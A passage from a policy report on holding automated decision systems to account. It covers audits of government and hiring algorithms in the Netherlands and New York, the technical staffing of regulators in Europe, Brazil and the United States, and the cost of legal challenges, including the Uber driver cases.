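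Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems and summaries of their waivers. These can show that a system exists and whether people can appeal, but the memorandum does not require agencies to publish how many people appealed or how many won.

Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing AI and other technology in six states to check requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, including some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, according to KFF. If Medicare published the refusals, appeals and reversals from this trial separately, researchers could calculate how often people challenge decisions in a programme designed around software, and compare the result with the 6.4% who appealed in traditional Medicare in 2022.

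## Auditors and the power to inspect an algorithm

Michigan discovered how many of its fraud findings were wrong by reviewing its old cases, including those of people who had never appealed. An audit works in much the same way. The auditor examines many decisions at once, or the system that produces them, and compares them with a standard such as a statute. Nobody has to complain first, so an audit can uncover errors affecting people who do not know that software refused them. An individual has to start an appeal, but it can lead to a new decision for that person, whereas an audit changes nobody's decision until someone acts on the findings.

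### Who can demand what

State audit offices, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, examine public bodies and usually report to a parliament. Regulators can also inspect private companies and order them to change what they do. Private auditors work under a contract with the company they audit, which normally chooses and pays them.

| Auditor | Source code | Data, logs and interviews | Can it force a change? |
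|---|---|---|---|
| State audit office | Usually, if the public body holds the code | Yes, from public bodies | No, it reports and recommends |
| Data protection authority under the GDPR | Yes, if it needs the code for its task | Yes | Yes, with orders, bans and fines |
| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Only if documents, data and tests were not enough | Yes | Yes, it can take a system off the market |
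| Private auditor | Only if the client agrees | Only what the client provides | No |

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority order a controller to provide any information the authority needs, audit the controller, and access all the personal data relevant to its task. The authority can also enter premises and inspect equipment, subject to national procedural rules. It could therefore check whether a credit agency's explanation matches its calculation, which CK could not do in Vienna. Authorities often use milder methods, such as sending controllers questions, as they did in the 2024 examination of access requests.

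The AI Act gives similar powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products meet EU rules. Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give these authorities full access to its documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. The authorities can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

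As adopted in 2024, Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for Annex III uses. If the documents do not settle whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. In 2025 the Commission proposed routing requests for documents through that authority as well. There is little to request yet, because providers do not have to prepare this documentation until December 2027.

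Under Article 20, paragraph 2, of Brazil's data protection law (LGPD), the data protection authority (ANPD) can audit a company for discrimination if the company pleads secrecy instead of explaining a decision. Tocchetto and Freitas (2022), in *A revisão de decisões tomadas com base no tratamento automatizado de dados*, find it hard to imagine a case in which a company would not plead secrecy. They conclude that the right to an explanation depends in practice on the ANPD, although the ANPD acts only after a person has made a request. The ANPD also has a general power to audit controllers under Article 55-J, so it could examine a scoring system without waiting for a company to refuse an explanation.

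The ANPD does not appear to have announced any audit under paragraph 2, and as long as an audit is unlikely, a company risks little by pleading secrecy. In an article that won second place in the ANPD's essay competition, the law student Isadora Valadares Assunção proposes building regulation on paragraph 2 and making companies publish more, so that people outside the ANPD can check their systems too (*III Prêmio Danilo Doneda de Artigos Científicos*, 2025).

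The United States has no general regulator of automated decisions. State comptrollers and federal inspectors general audit public programmes, and agencies that enforce credit, consumer or discrimination law can demand records from companies they investigate. New York City went further with hiring software and required employers to hire an auditor.

### What the Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit began with a general study and a list of requirements for algorithms, because the government had no such list. The court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that the government's use of algorithms centred on its own interests. It recommended that people be able to find out where to ask questions and lodge objections.

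*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) applied this list to nine algorithms from nine organisations. The auditors looked for algorithms in use that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included both simple and complex ones. One sent traffic fines to the right address. Another paid housing benefit automatically if an application clearly met the conditions, and passed other applications to an official.

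Three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not:

- The police used a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely, but did not check it for bias.
- The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.
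- The bodies that handled housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses had weak general controls over their computer systems.

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. These are failures of control, and the auditors did not report how many people had received a wrong decision. A police force that never checks its system for bias may or may not have a biased one. Without the audit, however, the people affected could not have learned that nobody had checked for bias.

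The Court of Audit returned to the subject in October 2024 with a survey of AI in central government. It found 70 departments and agencies using AI, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Of the systems in use, 124 processed information and 82 had regulatory and compliance roles. Most government systems fell into the "minimal risk" class, but the auditors warned that these could still threaten privacy. Such a survey gives auditors a list of systems to test, which they need because people rarely complain about software they have not heard of.

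Local audit offices can examine the algorithms that cities use. In 2021, Rotterdam's office investigated a model that scored people on welfare for fraud risk. It warned that the model may have used gender and residential area, according to Compact, the accounting firm KPMG's magazine. A member of parliament then asked about algorithms in other municipalities, but the interior minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, decided against a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for investigating their own. Residents elsewhere therefore depend on their own council or audit office to investigate.

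### New York's hiring law

Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not forbid a low one.

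Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software, and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight needs an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, could find only around 20 employers in the whole city that had published an audit.

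An employer that published nothing may not have broken the law, because it might not have used such a tool or might have decided that its tool did not count. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied, and most employers in the sample hired Cornell graduates. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many should have published, which is the same problem as with the rate of use in Europe.

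The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, which might cost more than the city's fine. *Auditing Work*, which drew on 16 interviews, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

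The quality of the audits was also uncertain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that the law sets no requirements for the data, and that some audits seem to use data from outside New York. They sell auditing software, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but an audit of applicants in another state may well reveal little about applicants in New York.

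### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received very few. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints at the time of its publication. In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council only that the number was not significant (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

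A job applicant has little chance of making a useful complaint, because they would have to know that the employer used a tool, that the rules covered the tool, and that the employer had not published an audit. Even the students, who were trained and knew what to look for, often could not find this out.

People who tried to complain often failed to reach the right office. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

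The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies published the results. All 32 companies were identified through the audits they had published, so neither check covered employers that had published nothing, where the more serious violations are likely to be.

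*Null Compliance* says that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thought it could. The Comptroller is probably right, since the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas and the department's own defence was that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations.

### Finding unequal errors

Even an honest New York audit could miss a serious form of discrimination, because impact ratios compare how often a tool selects people from each group, not how often it is wrong about them. In an invented example, software decides benefit applications from two groups, and the auditor knows which applicants were eligible.

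| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 7,600 (76%) | 1,520 (76%) |
| Eligible | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Eligible but refused | 800 (10% of the eligible) | 320 (20% of the eligible) |
| Ineligible but approved | 400 (20% of the ineligible) | 240 (60% of the ineligible) |

The approval rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But an eligible person in group B is twice as likely to be refused as one in group A. The approval rates don't show this because the software also approves many more ineligible people in group B.

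To find the difference, an auditor needs a record of every decision, including approvals, and each applicant's group. The auditor also needs the right answer for each case, which is the hardest to get. The software's records contain only its own answers, so someone has to re-examine a random sample of files without seeing what the software decided.

Appeals are a poor substitute for this sample. Suppose 40% of the wrongly refused people in group A appeal and win, but only 10% in group B do, perhaps because fewer people in group B can find help. Group A would then have 320 successful appeals and group B 32, or 3.2% and 1.6% of each group's applicants. An auditor who relied on appeals would mistakenly conclude that the software treated group A worse.

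The sample also has to be large. If the auditor re-examines 100 files from each group, they should find about eight wrongful refusals in group A and 16 in group B, a gap that could be due to chance. With 500 files from each, they should find about 40 and 80, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. At an hour per file, those 1,000 files would take one person about 27 weeks. Small groups are even harder to audit. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the published audits omitted 20% of the impact ratios.

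Organisations often do not record ethnicity, and European law restricts when they may. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of a system that the Dutch student-finance agency used to select students for checks. The auditors used a tool that works without data on ethnicity. It clusters people with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats differently. The tool can show auditors where to look, but they must still find out who is in an unusual cluster and whether the difference is justified.

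Organisations may also delete records before auditors can use them. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An auditor who arrives a year after a bank made its loans, when it is clear which borrowers repaid, may find that the bank has deleted the logs.

### What happened after the audits

Critics often object that audits produce paperwork and change little. Some New York employers paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it to themselves, which is good evidence for this objection. At least one employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs in order to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because nobody tested the recruiters who made the decisions instead.

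Auditors of public bodies have had mixed results. After the Dutch audit of 2022, the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the audited organisations on the shortcomings. In New York, the Comptroller audited the city government's use of AI in 2023. More than three years later, the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026).

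The city's consumer department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations on the hiring law in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, use the city's technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found, or to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, so it would continue to depend on them.

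That may have changed in 2026 under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and priorities that include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

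Audits can also lead an organisation to abandon a useful system. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned of this after the country's Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Staff then had to do more by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Michigan's review had more effect on individuals than any of these audits, because it ended in refunds. An audit rule could likewise require an organisation to reopen every decision affected by an error the auditor finds. Local Law 144 does not even require an employer to stop using a tool that fails.

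Connecticut's 2026 act, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on the New York law but leaves out the compulsory audit. Employers will have to tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). They also have some reason to test for bias, because courts may consider evidence of testing in discrimination cases, but this applies only if an applicant sues.

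## Technical staff in regulators and agencies

A regulator with the power to inspect a company's software still needs someone who can interpret what the company hands over. Lawyers can demand the records, decide which law applies and defend the result in court, but they usually cannot tell from a database export whether an employee influenced a refusal or whether the company gave the real reason for it.

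### One investigation, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a phone company refuses an applicant because she scored 55 points and needed 60, and she complains to a data protection authority. The company replies that an employee decides every application and that her payment record was the main reason for the refusal. A lawyer could compare this reply with the company's written procedure, which would probably agree with it, while a technologist can test whether the reply is true.

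The technologist's first job is to copy the evidence, because companies update their software and delete old logs. The technologist needs the decision logs, the applicant's data as it stood on the day of the decision, and the version of the software the company was using then.

The technologist would next check whether the decision was automated. Suppose the company refused 2,000 people that month. The logs record when the software produced each score, when an employee opened the file and when the refusal email went out. In 1,900 cases the email went out before anyone had opened the file, so the logs show no human influence on the decision. In the other 100, an employee opened the file for a few seconds and never changed the result. Lawyers would then only need to argue about whether a few seconds can count as human involvement in those 100 cases. But an employee may have studied the application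 in another program, so the technologist would also ask for that program's logs and interview some of the staff.

The technologist then runs the applicant's data through the old version of the software. If it returns 55, the company's record of her score is accurate. If it returns 61, either the data or the software has changed or the score came from somewhere else, and the company has to explain the difference.

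The last step is to test the company's explanation. The applicant's payment record earned her 25 points, and the technologist finds that the maximum is 27. A perfect record would have brought her total to 57, and the company would still have refused her. Her neighbourhood earned 8 points out of a possible 20, so she would have passed with a better-rated address. The company's explanation was wrong, and she could not have learned this from a list of her own scores. The answer is rarely this clear with a model that learns from past data, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others and the tester has to change several at once.

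Uber and the Dutch authority disagree about whether employees reviewed drivers' cases, and the same kind of records could do much to settle the question.

Some tests need no access to a company's or agency's systems. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbots on American state websites about unemployment benefits. Of the 26 they tried, ten could not answer even the simplest question. Florida's told a user that $7,000 was not greater than $4,500. Typing in the questions was easy, but checking the answers required knowing each state's benefit rules. A regulator testing a lender or an employer likewise needs staff who know how to test the system and the rules that apply to it, ideally working on the same case.

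### How few specialists Europe had

The best-known count of these specialists comes from *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) by Brave, a company that makes a privacy-focused web browser and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Brave asked the authorities how many employees with a technical background worked on investigations or enforcement, leaving out those who only maintained the office computers. The EU countries and Britain had 305 such posts, some of them vacant. Germany's federal and regional authorities had 101 of them.

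Half of the national authorities had five technical specialists or fewer, and seven had no more than two. Staffing did not depend on budget alone, since Britain's authority had three times the budget of France's but employed 22 specialists, compared with 28 in France.

European regulators receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, so there was about one specialist for every 330 complaints. Most complaints, such as those about unwanted marketing, need no technical work. But an investigation like the one above could take a specialist weeks, so an authority with two specialists could run very few at a time.

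Brave counted posts but did not ask what the specialists worked on. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *GDPR in practice* (2024) is a better source on that. It draws on 70 interviews, held between June 2022 and June 2023, with staff of all 27 national authorities. In most countries the agency spoke separately to the head of the authority, an official in charge of international cooperation, and one who handled complaints or investigations.

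The interviewees said their workload had grown faster than their budgets. The GDPR obliges an authority to handle every complaint, including petty and repetitive ones, and many authorities put complaints ahead of their other work. Some interviewees said they had no resources left to open investigations on their own initiative. An authority that only handles complaints will rarely look at a hiring tool or a benefit model, since few people complain about them.

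Several interviewees also found it hard to recruit people with the right skills. Private companies compete for the same technologists, and in some countries authorities must hire through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists whom the authority then has to train. Others had trouble assessing electronic evidence or getting companies to cooperate, which companies in many countries are not obliged to do. Riehle (2024) reports in *GDPR in Practice* that most respondents thought the GDPR ill-equipped in practice to regulate new technologies, although a majority of authorities considered its tools adequate in theory.

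Regulators have an interest in saying they need more money, and interviews cannot show how many more investigations they would have opened with it. But the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had reported the same shortages in 2010 and 2014, when the regulators had fewer tasks.

### Sharing experts

If most countries cannot hire enough specialists, they could share them. Brave proposed a technical investigation unit at the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board, with a substantial permanent staff and a few people on loan from national authorities. The Board instead has the Support Pool of Experts, which commissions outside specialists to write reports, training courses and software that every authority can use.

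In 2025 the European Data Protection Board published the results of seven such projects and launched nine more. One report, by Kris Shrishak, explains how to test AI systems for bias and how to put people's data rights into practice in them. Another explains how to assess the privacy risks of large language models. The pool also released a new version of a tool for auditing websites.

A written method can save a good deal of time for a small authority that has never tested a scoring model. But the outside experts do not read a particular company's logs, so the authority still needs someone to apply the method. The work is also slow for such a fast-moving subject. Shrishak finished the bias report in March 2024, but the Board did not publish it until January 2025. The Board has since decided to put its two AI training courses online in a form that outsiders can help update.

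The secretariat had only 47 staff in 2025, including some who provided administrative support, and the Board's whole budget was €8.8 million. The secretariat's head, Isabelle Vereecken, said that staffing no longer matched needs and that she should have asked for more from the start. The secretariat obtained an increase for 2026.

### New authorities under the AI Act

The AI Act gives national regulators another set of tasks. It required each member state to name, by 2 August 2025, at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify some AI systems. Article 70 requires both to have adequate technical, financial and human resources.

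Most countries missed it. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act, the 27 member states stood as follows:

| Status | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or a bill or announcement pending | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
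| Neither named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The official list was shorter, with eight national contact points in March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. Even a country in the first row may not offer people much yet. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from August, said that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints, although a Danish law in force for a year names three authorities. The law may have named them before they were ready to handle complaints.

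None of these lists shows how many people the authorities employ or whether any of them can test a model. The authorities also have different backgrounds. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Cyprus its communications regulator and Ireland 15 existing bodies, while Luxembourg's bill proposes the data protection authority. A cybersecurity agency probably has people who can read logs, but it may never have dealt with a rejected job applicant. A data protection authority is more likely to have experience with individual complaints but lack staff who can read logs.

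The delay of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives governments more time to hire technical staff, and people will have few violations to report before then. After that, the staffing gap will matter because the Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement.

The European Commission's AI Office cannot make up for a shortage of technical staff in national regulators. It supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and mostly leaves hiring and credit systems to the member states. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

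### Brazil's regulator grows

Brazil's government created its data protection authority, the ANPD, without staff of its own and without additional spending, according to a student thesis on the authority's finances (Souza, 2024). The ANPD told the Chamber of Deputies that it had 50 public servants in 2021 and 157 in 2025. Contractors and interns brought the total to 218 in September 2025.

A provisional measure turned Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, into a regulatory agency, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026 with *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026). The reform created 200 permanent posts for specialists in data protection regulation and enforcement. The ANPD also ran a selection in 2025 for up to 213 temporary staff, and *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026) transferred 66 management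 and advisory positions to it. *Cronologia*, by Palhares and Villela (2026), who work at a law firm, puts the potential total for 2026 at more than 400.

Much of this has yet to be put into practice. The agency is only now preparing its first competitive examination, for 50 immediate vacancies, and candidates will sit it in 2027 (Gullino, 2026, *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*). Pay may also limit whom it can attract. On 1 December the ANPD opened the post of head of security-incident investigations to people from outside the civil service, at R$14,419.69 a month. Queiroz (2026) calculates in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* that this is about half of what a private company would pay an information security manager. The post deals with data leaks, but a person who could test a credit model would face a similar choice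 between public and private pay.

| Authority | Staff | Population | Staff per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2025 | 157 | 213 million | 0.7 |
| Brazil, if it reaches 400 | 400 | 213 million | 1.9 |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | 680 | 67 million | 10 |
| Ireland, 2020 | about 140 | 5 million | 28 |

The British and Irish figures come from Brave's report and are five years older than the first Brazilian one, so the gap today may be wider. The comparison is imperfect because Britain's authority also handles freedom of information, and Ireland's supervises Google and Facebook for the whole EU. Even so, Brazil would need more than 2,000 staff to match Britain's 2020 ratio.

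The ANPD's duties have grown along with its staff. In September 2025 it also became responsible for Brazil's new law protecting children online. Many of the new specialists may work on that law, which would leave few to help finish the rules on automated decisions.

### Benefit offices in the United States

The United States has no data protection authority, and its capacity lies in the agencies that run programmes or enforce particular laws. In 2025 several of those agencies lost staff or tried to cut them. The Department of Homeland Security moved to close its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which took complaints about the department's conduct. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which checks whether lenders give refused borrowers proper reasons, tried to dismiss most of its employees, who challenged this in court. The Social Security Administration set out to cut thousands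 of jobs. Having fewer examiners makes it less likely that a lender will be caught sending vague refusal letters, and having fewer staff to handle appeals lengthens the wait for disability claimants.

Some technical help had already ended. In 2021 Congress gave the Department of Labor $2 billion to improve state unemployment systems. The department sent "Tiger Teams" of specialists from several fields to 36 states. Their recommendations included automation to clear backlogs. In 2023 Congress took back half of the money, and Ho and colleagues report that the teams lost their funding.

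An older rule governs who may decide a claim. Since 1939, federal law has required states to choose unemployment insurance staff on merit, after reports that governors' parties were filling the offices with incompetent supporters. Food assistance has a similar rule. The requirement helps claimants in one respect, because an official with a secure job can refuse a politician's request to cut off people's benefits.

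The merit-staff rule is hard to apply to software. In January 2021 the Department of Labor told states that only merit staff may analyse the facts of a claim and decide it, and that automated systems may not make findings of fraud, as Michigan's had done. The department's 2012 handbook, however, allows automated decisions on some issues if the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Another federal policy, from the 1960s, treats data processing as a commercial service that government should buy from companies. As a result, the people who know how the program reached its recommendation often work for a contractor rather than for the state, whose employee must sign the decision.

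Claims can also increase faster than states can hire people to process them. During the pandemic, unemployment claims reached as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed three times as many staff, but increased its staff by 42%. Human handling does not guarantee a correct decision either. In 2023, states handled nearly half of their food assistance refusals improperly or without adequate notice.

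Ho and colleagues want merit staff to spend less time signing individual decisions and more time testing systems before agencies use them, checking random samples of decisions, and handling difficult cases and appeals themselves. This fits the evidence that officials who see only a recommendation seldom overrule it. Random checks would also cover people who never appeal.

A second part of the proposal is less convincing. It would let agencies treat the facts as leading to one conclusion whenever tests show that staff using AI make fewer mistakes than staff without it. In the article's example, the error rate falls from 25% to 15%. That is a good reason to adopt the tool, but it doesn't show that the facts of a particular claim allow only one answer. Fifteen claimants in every hundred would still get a wrong decision, and under the rule's present wording they could argue that a person should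 have considered the facts.

### Does more staff mean more enforcement?

Most EU data protection authorities had more staff in 2024 than in 2020. If staff were the main constraint, decisions about automated systems should have become more common, but the six fines described earlier show no such rise. Two date from 2021, none from 2022, and one from each year since. The list is incomplete and leaves out orders and reprimands, so it may have missed a modest increase, but it gives no sign of a large one.

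Comparing countries does not support the claim either. Spain had 36 technical specialists in 2020, the most outside Germany, but issued none of the six fines. Italy had eight and issued three. The Netherlands had four, and a year later its authority began the investigation that led to the €825 million fine on Uber. Where companies have their headquarters and what an authority chooses to investigate seem to matter more than team size. In Brazil, the ANPD's staff tripled between 2021 and 2025, yet the agency concluded only about eight sanction proceedings in its first six years.

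Staff may still matter, for two reasons. Investigations take years, so a specialist hired in 2023 may not contribute to a decision until 2028. The Dutch authority took more than five years over Uber's deactivations. Authorities may also have assigned new staff to the growing pile of complaints, as interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights suggest, in which case even skilled staff could not have produced more cases about software.

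In checking compliance with New York's hiring law, the city's consumer department, which had no expertise in AI, found one potential problem in the same material where the State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The difference may partly reflect how strictly each read the law, but it suggests that more staff with the same training would not have found the rest. A government that wants more decisions on automated systems would probably get more from a few technical posts reserved for investigations the regulator starts on its own initiative than from spreading the same money across the whole agency.

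## Who pays for a challenge

A regulator can employ a technologist to test a credit model, but a person who wants to test one refusal has to hire an expert and usually a lawyer, and their combined fees often exceed what the refusal cost that person.

### The arithmetic of one claim

In an invented example, a lender's software overestimates a borrower's risk, and she pays €1,200 too much in interest. She has a 60% chance of winning a challenge, for which a lawyer would charge €3,000 and an expert to test the software €5,000. As in many European countries, the loser pays a fixed sum towards the winner's costs, here €2,000.

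Suppose the same error affected 1,000 borrowers who sue together and can share one expert report. The lawyers charge €150,000, the expert charges €20,000, and the fixed sum is €30,000.

| | One borrower | 1,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | €1,200 | €1,200,000 |
| Lawyers and expert | €8,000 | €170,000 |
| Result if they win | −€4,800 | +€1,060,000 |
| Result if they lose | −€10,000 | −€200,000 |
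| Average result | −€6,880 | +€556,000 |

The single borrower loses money even if she wins, so she will not sue however strong her case is. Members of the group gain an average of €556 each after costs, and at these costs the group would break even with about 230 members.

Someone still has to find those 230 people, most of whom do not know about the error, advance €170,000 and accept a 40% risk of losing €200,000. The calculation also works only for claims for money. A person who wants reasons or a second decision wins no money to pay a lawyer with, and combining her claim with similar ones doesn't change that.

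### Complaints, associations and funders in Europe

In the EU, a person can challenge a decision for free by complaining to a data protection authority, which pays for its own lawyers and technologists. But the person loses control of the case and gets no compensation from it, as the French Uber drivers found.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and to claim compensation if national law allows it. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, which helps people who have never heard of the decision. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that German consumer associations could sue Meta without authorisation.

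The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, goes further for consumers. Every member state must let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, seek court orders and compensation for a whole group. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, and individual consumers normally owe nothing if the case fails. A borrower refused a loan could benefit, but a blocked driver or rejected job applicant is not suing as a consumer and needs another national procedure. The Netherlands has one, the WAMCA, which has allowed collective compensation claims on almost any subject since 2020. CMS (2025), a law firm, calls the European mechanisms a patchwork.

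These laws specify who may sue, but the association must find the money itself. Dutch lawyers may not, in principle, work entirely for a success fee, according to Osborne Clarke's *Litigation funding in class actions under the WAMCA*. An association without reserves or donors therefore often turns to a litigation funder, a company that pays for the case in return for a share of any proceeds.

### Public bodies that sue in Brazil

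Brazil puts more of the cost on the state. Under a 1985 law, public prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and established associations can bring a collective civil action. They do not have to advance court or expert fees, and an association that loses owes the other side's costs only if it acted in bad faith. The LGPD expressly lets people enforce their data rights collectively.

In 2018 the consumer institute Idec used this procedure against the operator of a São Paulo metro line, whose advertising screens had cameras that analysed passengers' faces. Idec won in 2021. Compensation for harm to the public goes to a public fund, so the passengers received none of it. A court can also hold a company liable for individual losses, but each victim must then come forward and prove the amount, so this does not help people who do not know they lost anything.

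A person cannot make a prosecutor take up a case. Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, but many judicial districts have none. Small-claims courts are cheap for a single driver, but they do not hear collective actions, so they cannot rule on a platform's practice for everyone it affects.

### Class actions and fee awards in the United States

American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, win or lose. That removes the risk of paying the other side's legal fees, but someone who wins a small claim can still owe their own lawyer more than the award.

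Class actions are one way to fund a challenge. A few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and their lawyers often fund the case in return for a share of any money recovered. Companies can block class actions by contract. The US Supreme Court has upheld clauses that send disputes to private arbitration and forbid group claims, for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018. Someone refused a public benefit has signed no such contract, which may be one reason so many American cases about algorithms concern public programmes.

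Under a 1976 law, a judge can order state or local officials to pay the lawyers of people who win a civil-rights case, including one about due process, even when no money is at stake. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in February 2025 in *Lackey v. Stinnie*. Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licences over unpaid court fines, and the state then repealed the law. The Court held that the drivers had not prevailed, because no judge had finally decided the case. If a court temporarily blocks a state's benefit software, the state can now withdraw the software and may owe the claimants' lawyers nothing.

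People who cannot pay a lawyer may get help from one of about 130 local organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for civil legal aid. Since 1996 Congress has barred these organisations from taking part in class actions, even with money from other sources. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the people in the home-care case, receives this funding. That helps explain why its first court order protected only those who had sued, while the ACLU of Idaho, which was free to represent a class, won protection for everyone in Idaho's programme.

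### The Uber and Ola lawsuits

The case of the four blocked drivers at the start of this report was one of three that Worker Info Exchange brought in support of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* describes the other two, also appeals in Amsterdam, one by six British drivers who wanted their data from Uber and one by three who wanted theirs from Ola, another ride-hailing company.

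In the first round, in 2021, the drivers won on some points and lost on others. In April that year the court also ordered Uber to reinstate several dismissed drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. But Uber had not defended that case, so nobody had tested the drivers' account. The appeal judgments of April 2023 carry more weight. The judges treated several kinds of decision as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for fraud. They also ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain such decisions, according to Eurofound.

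No funder looking for a return would have paid for these cases, because a successful access request produces documents rather than money. The €584,000 in penalties arose only because Uber disobeyed the court. The union and Worker Info Exchange do not appear to have published what they spent. Their interest went well beyond the 13 claims, since each ruling applied to methods that Uber and Ola used on all their drivers.

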